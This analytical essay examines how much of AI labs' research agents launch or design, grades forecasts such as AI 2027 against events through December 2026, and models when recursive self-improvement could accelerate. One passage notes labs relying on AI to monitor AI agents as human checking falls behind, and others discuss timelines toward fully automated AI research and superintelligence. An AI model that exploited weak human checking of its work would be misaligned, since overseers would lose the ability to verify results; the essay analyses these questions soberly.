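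Agents launch most experiments under all four models, so a lab's announcement that agents had launched 95% of its experiments wouldn't favor any of the models, though people would probably treat it as evidence of an explosion. The share of experiments that agents design is more useful because it separates the models in which people remain central from those in which they don't. But even if agents designed every experiment, that wouldn't show whether progress was about to accelerate or level off. One would have to measure how much the experiments achieve.

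### Can research taste be trained?

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents will learn to choose experiments well. Anthropic concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce this ability. It argues that AI systems may learn this kind of judgment just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, which they once failed at. These precedents offer some support, but people can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, while it may take months to find out whether a research decision was right.

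Greenblatt gives a reason to expect slower improvement. He thinks taste transfers poorly between fields, and that AI acquires it either from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. A lab can't reward an agent for thousands of decisions about month-long runs, so taste in those decisions has to come mostly from pre-training, which is improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. However, he thought pre-training might advance unusually fast in 2026.

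In the spring he judged that AI was at least several years from matching top experts at using expensive resources. Jaffe and Sherburn's October finding that Opus 5.5 outperformed experts counts against his view, but the tasks could be scored quickly, and he expected AI to master that kind first. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had seen early results from P-Zero Research, apparently from the same evaluation, before their August update. Lifland slightly raised his parameter for how fast AI's taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3.

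Clark doubts that AI can yet produce radical new ideas. When mathematicians used a Gemini model on around 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, they got 13 solutions and considered one interesting. Clark also finds it mildly discouraging that people still cite a move AlphaGo played ten years ago as the best example of machine creativity. But he thinks this limit may matter less than it seems because, like Anthropic, he sees most progress in AI research as incremental. He compares the work to building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity, and says much of it consists of varying the settings of earlier experiments, which an AI could do.

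If Clark's Lego analogy is right, agents could design most experiments while people still supplied the few ideas that determine what everyone else works on. His forecast of a system that builds its successor doesn't depend on AI being original, though he expects slower progress if it isn't.

### Would the remaining human work become the bottleneck?

Researchers who agree about taste can still disagree about what happens when people do only a small part of the work. Anthropic argues that if directing research is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before, so development speeds up even if Claude never gains good taste. Anthropic has also seen limits to this. Code review is one, and another is that staff working with Claude now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

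Choosing among ideas matters more when there are many of them. If agents can generate a thousand reasonable experiments and the cluster has room for fifty, whoever picks the fifty is designing the research program, even if agents wrote every plan. The definition of the share by design captures this poorly because it counts only who proposed the question and set-up. A lab could report a high share by design while a small committee made all the important decisions.

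Checking the results may also limit the pace. According to 정, Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta and another signatory of the September paper, told the Wall Street Journal that labs now need AI to monitor AI agents because human abilities aren't enough. Unless AI can do this reliably, labs have to either slow their agents to a speed at which people can check them or accept results that nobody has properly checked.

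The slower camp in CSET's workshop argued more generally that the tasks AI automates first may be unusually easy to specify and grade, in which case rapid progress on them only gets research to the next obstacle sooner. The faster camp replied that apparent obstacles are often temporary. For instance, models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which could be due to a lack of general intelligence or merely to poor software around the model. CSET concluded that each side could explain away most of the evidence the other might produce.

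Some observations would still favor one side. CSET suggests watching whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that agents can't do, which would support the expanding pie. It also ranks research tasks from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments and setting strategy. The time agents take to move from one level to the next may help predict when they will be able to set strategy. But data on the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation. CSET knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments in January 2026, though there were several by October.

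### Asking for the share directly

CSET's report also suggests that labs track an indicator very close to the share by design, which is the ratio of compute spent on experiments that people mainly designed to compute spent on those that AI mainly designed. The ratio is meant as a sign of how far a lab's leaders trust its agents' taste. Unlike the three shares in the first section, it weights design by compute. At the invented lab, agents chose the questions for 300 of their 3,000 jobs. If those 300 were of average size for agent jobs, they used 10,000 of the lab's 500,000 GPU-hours. The agents' share would then be 2% on CSET's measure, compared with 7.5% by design and 20% by compute.

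Weighting by compute would prevent a lab from reaching one half with a few automated searches on tiny models. Lab leaders also rarely give thousands of processors to an idea they don't take seriously, so the measure reflects trust fairly well.

The September paper argues that governments should make labs report such figures. According to InfoCom, these include the share of research that AI has automated, the pace of progress, how labs divide their research spending and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors inside the companies would provide a second source. A rule that made labs report the share of automated research would also have to specify what they count.

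## The forecasts compared and checked against events up to December 2026

The forecasts predict different things, and few of them mention experiments. The table also includes the labs' own data because most of the forecasters rely on that data.

| Who | Date | What is predicted or counted | Launching or designing | Who measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, AI 2027 | April 2025 | Benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other quantities for 2025 | Neither | AI Futures Project | Missed overall, at about 65% of the predicted pace |
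| Same | April 2025 | Agents submit over half of jobs during 2026 (inferred from the story) | Launching | Nobody | Cannot be checked |
| Same | April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Launching | AI Futures Project | Not yet due |
| Same | April 2025 | Agents choose most experiments by mid-2027 (inferred) | Designing | Nobody | Not yet due |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Research intern by September 2026 | Launching, on request | OpenAI | Met on its own measure |
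| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Possibly designing | OpenAI | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder, medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Launching | AI Futures Project | Not yet due |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that can build its successor by the end of 2028, over 60% likely | Both | Nobody | Not yet due |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, about 26% likely | Both | Nobody | Not yet due |
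| Hinton, Bengio and others | September 2026 | Months-long research projects mostly automated within two years | Both | Nobody | Not yet due |
| OpenAI data | August to November 2026 | Agent running time, spending, unaided success | Launching, indirectly | OpenAI | Cannot be checked from outside |
| Anthropic data | September 2026 | Research work that Claude leads: 26% | Both, indirectly | Claude, compared with staff ratings | Cannot be checked from outside |

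Of the forecasts about research agents, only the intern forecast has both passed its date and had a result announced. The best available check on the others is to look at their intermediate predictions, and only AI 2027 made many of those.

### How AI 2027 scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grading, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, on 12 February 2026. For each prediction, they measured how fast the quantity moved as a percentage of its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The overall result was about 65%.

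They graded forecasts of benchmark scores, time horizons, the leading AI company's revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up research on AI software. None of these measures who designs or launches experiments. The speed-up, or uplift, is the closest, because in the scenario it results mainly from agents taking over research work. But uplift could also rise if people used AI to write code faster and still launched every experiment themselves.

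The results were uneven:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company was supposed to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI got there in October.
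- Computing power was mostly on pace, although no company appeared to have done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.
- Uplift was well behind.

The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. That is sensible, because the amount of computing power is less uncertain than the results it produces. But the averaging method alone moves the date of the scenario's superhuman coder by a year, since 84% would put it in July 2027 and 58% would put it in July 2028.

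METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace in a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the project's published curve, which contained an error.

A harder test of that prediction comes at the end of December 2026, when the central run reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Naam's comparison in November implied a benchmark horizon of roughly nine hours, less than a tenth of that. His estimate is rough, and Anthropic noted in June that METR had already described Mythos Preview as near the upper end of what it could measure. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the score of 104% came too early to mean much. The predicted curve gets steeper every month, so a trend can match it for a year and then fall far behind.

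### The puzzle of uplift

The score for uplift is low partly because the starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer when allowed to use AI. The project later estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

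Suppose uplift was originally estimated at 1.1 for the start of the year and forecast to reach 1.4 by the end (both numbers are invented). If the true values were 1.0 and 1.1, uplift rose by a third of the predicted amount, but measured from the original estimate of 1.1, it did not rise at all. The grading used the original estimate as its starting point, which correctly shows how far the world was behind the scenario but understates how fast uplift grew.

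The underlying data are also poor. The reader who raised the question said users of Opus 4.6 had reported speed-ups of 30% to 700%. The AI Futures Project replied that it badly wanted better estimates too.

Later evidence makes it less clear that uplift is behind AI 2027's schedule. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Cotra's calculation from METR's October data implied that Anthropic was improving its methods two to three times as fast as before October 2025. If so, Anthropic was on or ahead of the scenario's schedule. But her estimate starts from benchmark scores, which can rise faster for reasons other than AI uplift, such as an unusually good round of pre-training. The estimates of uplift are still too far apart to show whether AI 2027 is early or late.

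Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's qualitative descriptions of 2025 and found most of them on pace. In a comment that bears directly on experiments, they wrote that AI was helping a lot with coding but "not as much with other parts of AI research", and added that the scenario hadn't predicted that AI would be great at every part. They also found the race between labs closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

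In August 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which Kokotajlo summarized as about 75%. They had also changed what they graded, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and labs' internal models. The largest error in the new set was about how much the public would care about AI, which has no bearing on who runs experiments.

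### Shifting the scenario's dates

Dividing the time a step takes in the scenario by the pace gives the time it would take at that pace. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers become managers of agent teams in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. The last column reverses the calculation to show which point in the scenario December 2026 corresponds to.

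| Pace | January 2027 step (Agent-2) | March 2027 step (superhuman coder) | December 2026 corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | May 2026 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | July 2026 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2026 |

These dates are not forecasts, because they simply assume that one average pace applies to every part of the scenario and will hold for another year or more. The AI Futures Project did a similar calculation in February. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progress from automated coding to superintelligence that it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so a delay in the early steps tends to lengthen the later ones.

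On all three rows, labs in December 2026 should still be at the stage of Agent-1, the scatterbrained employee, but some of what happened in the autumn belongs to a later stage. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, which fits the description of researchers managing teams. On scored tasks, Opus 5.5's research taste is already better than Agent-2's.

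Other parts of the AI 2027 forecast are behind schedule. In the scenario, Agent-2 implements experiments almost as well as the best people, but OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of launching tasks without help. AI 2027 assumed that agents would master running experiments first and choosing them much later. So far, agents have been surprisingly good at choosing experiments when they have a score to guide them and surprisingly bad at starting runs on a real cluster, so a single pace can't describe their progress on both.

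### Why a larger share need not mean equally faster progress

The share of research work that Claude led at Anthropic grew more than 26-fold in six months, while METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loop between algorithms and AI capability to work out when it would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps getting faster even if the lab adds no people or chips.

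Each link in the loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link makes the whole loop weak. In the version they calibrate, progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The share of work that agents do is not a term in this condition. A higher share matters only if it raises the middle term, by getting more useful research out of each improvement in the models.

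Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate the third term at 6.5, which means tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

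They then estimate what the figure has been. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a ninefold gain.

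By autumn, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain with the company's best internal model. If capability kept rising at 14 ECI points a year, that model was about 23 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and the gain averaged 11% a point. The most recent step looks steeper, because the twelvefold figure was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling exceeds 15% a point if the two models are less than five points apart. At 14 points a year, five points take a little over four months, so the latest step may have been close to the 15% threshold.

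These figures almost certainly overstate the loop, because the survey answers concern people's own productivity and research also needs compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a twelvefold gain in labor speeds up research only about 3.5 times, or less than 6% for each of the 23 points.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. That would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below their own 9%. If research effort now grows fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to 23%. With both changes, it is 11%.

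Research effort may have sped up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and much of the growth may reflect that low starting point. The figure also covers the processors that agents run on, not the ones their experiments use. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of the calibration because nobody outside the labs knows how much the labs spend on each input.

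Two of the co-authors, who work at METR, wrote in a METR note (2026) that the calibration was very loose and meant as a first draft. They considered several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, found none of the evidence overwhelming, and concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The numbers above support that caution, because reasonable choices for one or two inputs are enough to change the answer.

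### How agents can run most experiments and still stall

One of the paper's models shows how the share can stay high while progress slows. Suppose training a model has two parts, each using 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only the second. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55 and the lab becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement to the same part lowers the total only to 50.5. This second improvement may have taken as many experiments as the first, but it made the lab only about 9% more efficient.

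Throughout this period, agents could be designing and launching nearly every experiment on the second part. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new model architectures. This matches the trials in which agents did well when they had a score and poorly when they had to decide what a fair test was. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

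People can also slow the work down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic called its code-review bottleneck a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Each extra launch adds results that somebody may have to check, so a rising share of launches by agents could lengthen the queue.

Research also tends to get harder as it goes on. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research effort rises while research productivity falls in a wide range of industries. Progress can still speed up if more contributors work in parallel and share what they learn, so the paper suggests testing for a "recursive gain" instead of speed. A recursive gain occurs when a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Under the paper's definition, recursive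 self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next.

The test separates the agents' share of experiments from progress quite well. If one generation of agents needs 1,000 experiments to make training 10% cheaper and the next needs 1,200 to cut the cost by another 10%, there is no recursive gain, even if the agents' share was 100% both times. The second improvement could still arrive sooner if the lab ran more experiments in parallel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that greater AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement.

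METR's finding that scores rose 1.9 times as fast is consistent with all this. A lab that moves from 10 points a year to 19 and stays there has gained a great deal from AI, but its progress isn't accelerating by itself. Evidence of that would be a pace that kept rising while staff and chips stayed the same. In practice both change, and according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

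### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Forecasts have been both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue, according to the AI Futures Project.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that forecasters had overshot, but argued that, as a group, they shouldn't change their views much because of it. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but Epoch AI argues that the two needn't go together, because someone can expect high scores soon and still think that scores reveal little about how close human-level AI is. For such a person, reaching a benchmark earlier or later than forecast is a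 weak reason to move the date of full automation.

In 2026 the errors have more often been underestimates of AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions that its author made in mid-January. By early March the forecast for the 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year, and later thought this prediction had failed too, but the case was less clear on a closer look.

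The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A few months of data can evidently shift a careful forecaster's dates in either direction, which is a reason not to give the latest revision much more weight than earlier ones.

Some longer forecasts are still open. In August 2025, a pilot study by METR asked how likely growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was to triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave it 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's finding of 1.9 doesn't resolve the question because it concerns benchmark scores at a single company, but both groups might well give higher probabilities now.

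Anthropic has made one of the boldest forecasts, that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this a probability of about 6%, using a definition its author had to supply. The forecast also looks unlikely because Anthropic's own index showed no work at full autonomy in August 2026, and "powerful AI" would presumably be autonomous in most research work. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders see much earlier whether the forecast was on course.

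### Weaknesses that the forecasts share

Nearly everyone in the table who has reported a result graded their own work. The main danger is that the grader makes dozens of small choices while knowing how each would affect the result. The result needn't be flattering, and the AI Futures Project gave itself a fairly low mark. Kokotajlo also treats the grading as evidence for his current forecast, so dropping a few old predictions affects both how good the scenario looks and when he expects automated coding.

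A forecast is also easier to check when its terms are defined in advance. OpenAI published its definition of a research intern in the same post where it declared success. The AI Futures Project defined a superhuman coder two years before March 2027, the date in its story, so its forecast could clearly fail when that date arrives.

OpenAI changed its units for agents' running time and success rates between reports. The newer measures are arguably better, but plotting the September and November figures on one chart would show changes that never happened. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by keeping its list of tasks fixed.

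Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard way to measure automation and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company would like other labs to publish comparable figures. But if OpenAI rated its own tasks on the same scale with its own model as judge, a ten-point difference between the companies could come from the work, the task list or the judge.

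Finally, the series are very short. The trends in OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index are each calculated from two dates, and forecasts for 2028 extend trends like these for three or four times as long as anyone has observed them. More monthly figures would help.

### What outsiders had verified by December 2026

No outside evaluator appears to have verified any figure for the share of research work that agents do at OpenAI or Anthropic. No one appears to have independently reproduced OpenAI's agent-workday figures or success rates either.

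METR has come closest to checking the 26% from outside. Its October assessment of Anthropic gives an independent figure for the pace of progress, but to confirm the 26%, METR would have had to sample Anthropic's task categories, read the same Slack threads and assign levels itself. It doesn't appear to have published anything of that kind. Its criticism of Anthropic's February staff survey did at least show that some internal numbers deserve little weight.

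The best outside evidence on who designs experiments is still METR's assessment of four frontier labs. It counts against the strongest claim, that agents set a lab's research agenda or budget, but does not establish who chooses the thousands of smaller experiments.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much labs spend on running models for research. For experiments, the best figure they could cite was an outside estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that never became a product. They ask labs for data including the share of technical advances that AI produced, but not for data on who submits the experiments. The share of advances would come closer to measuring successful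 design than any count of jobs.

Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. How much this adds will depend on whether the evaluators can see the raw records and publish most of their best evidence, which Anthropic didn't let METR do in October.
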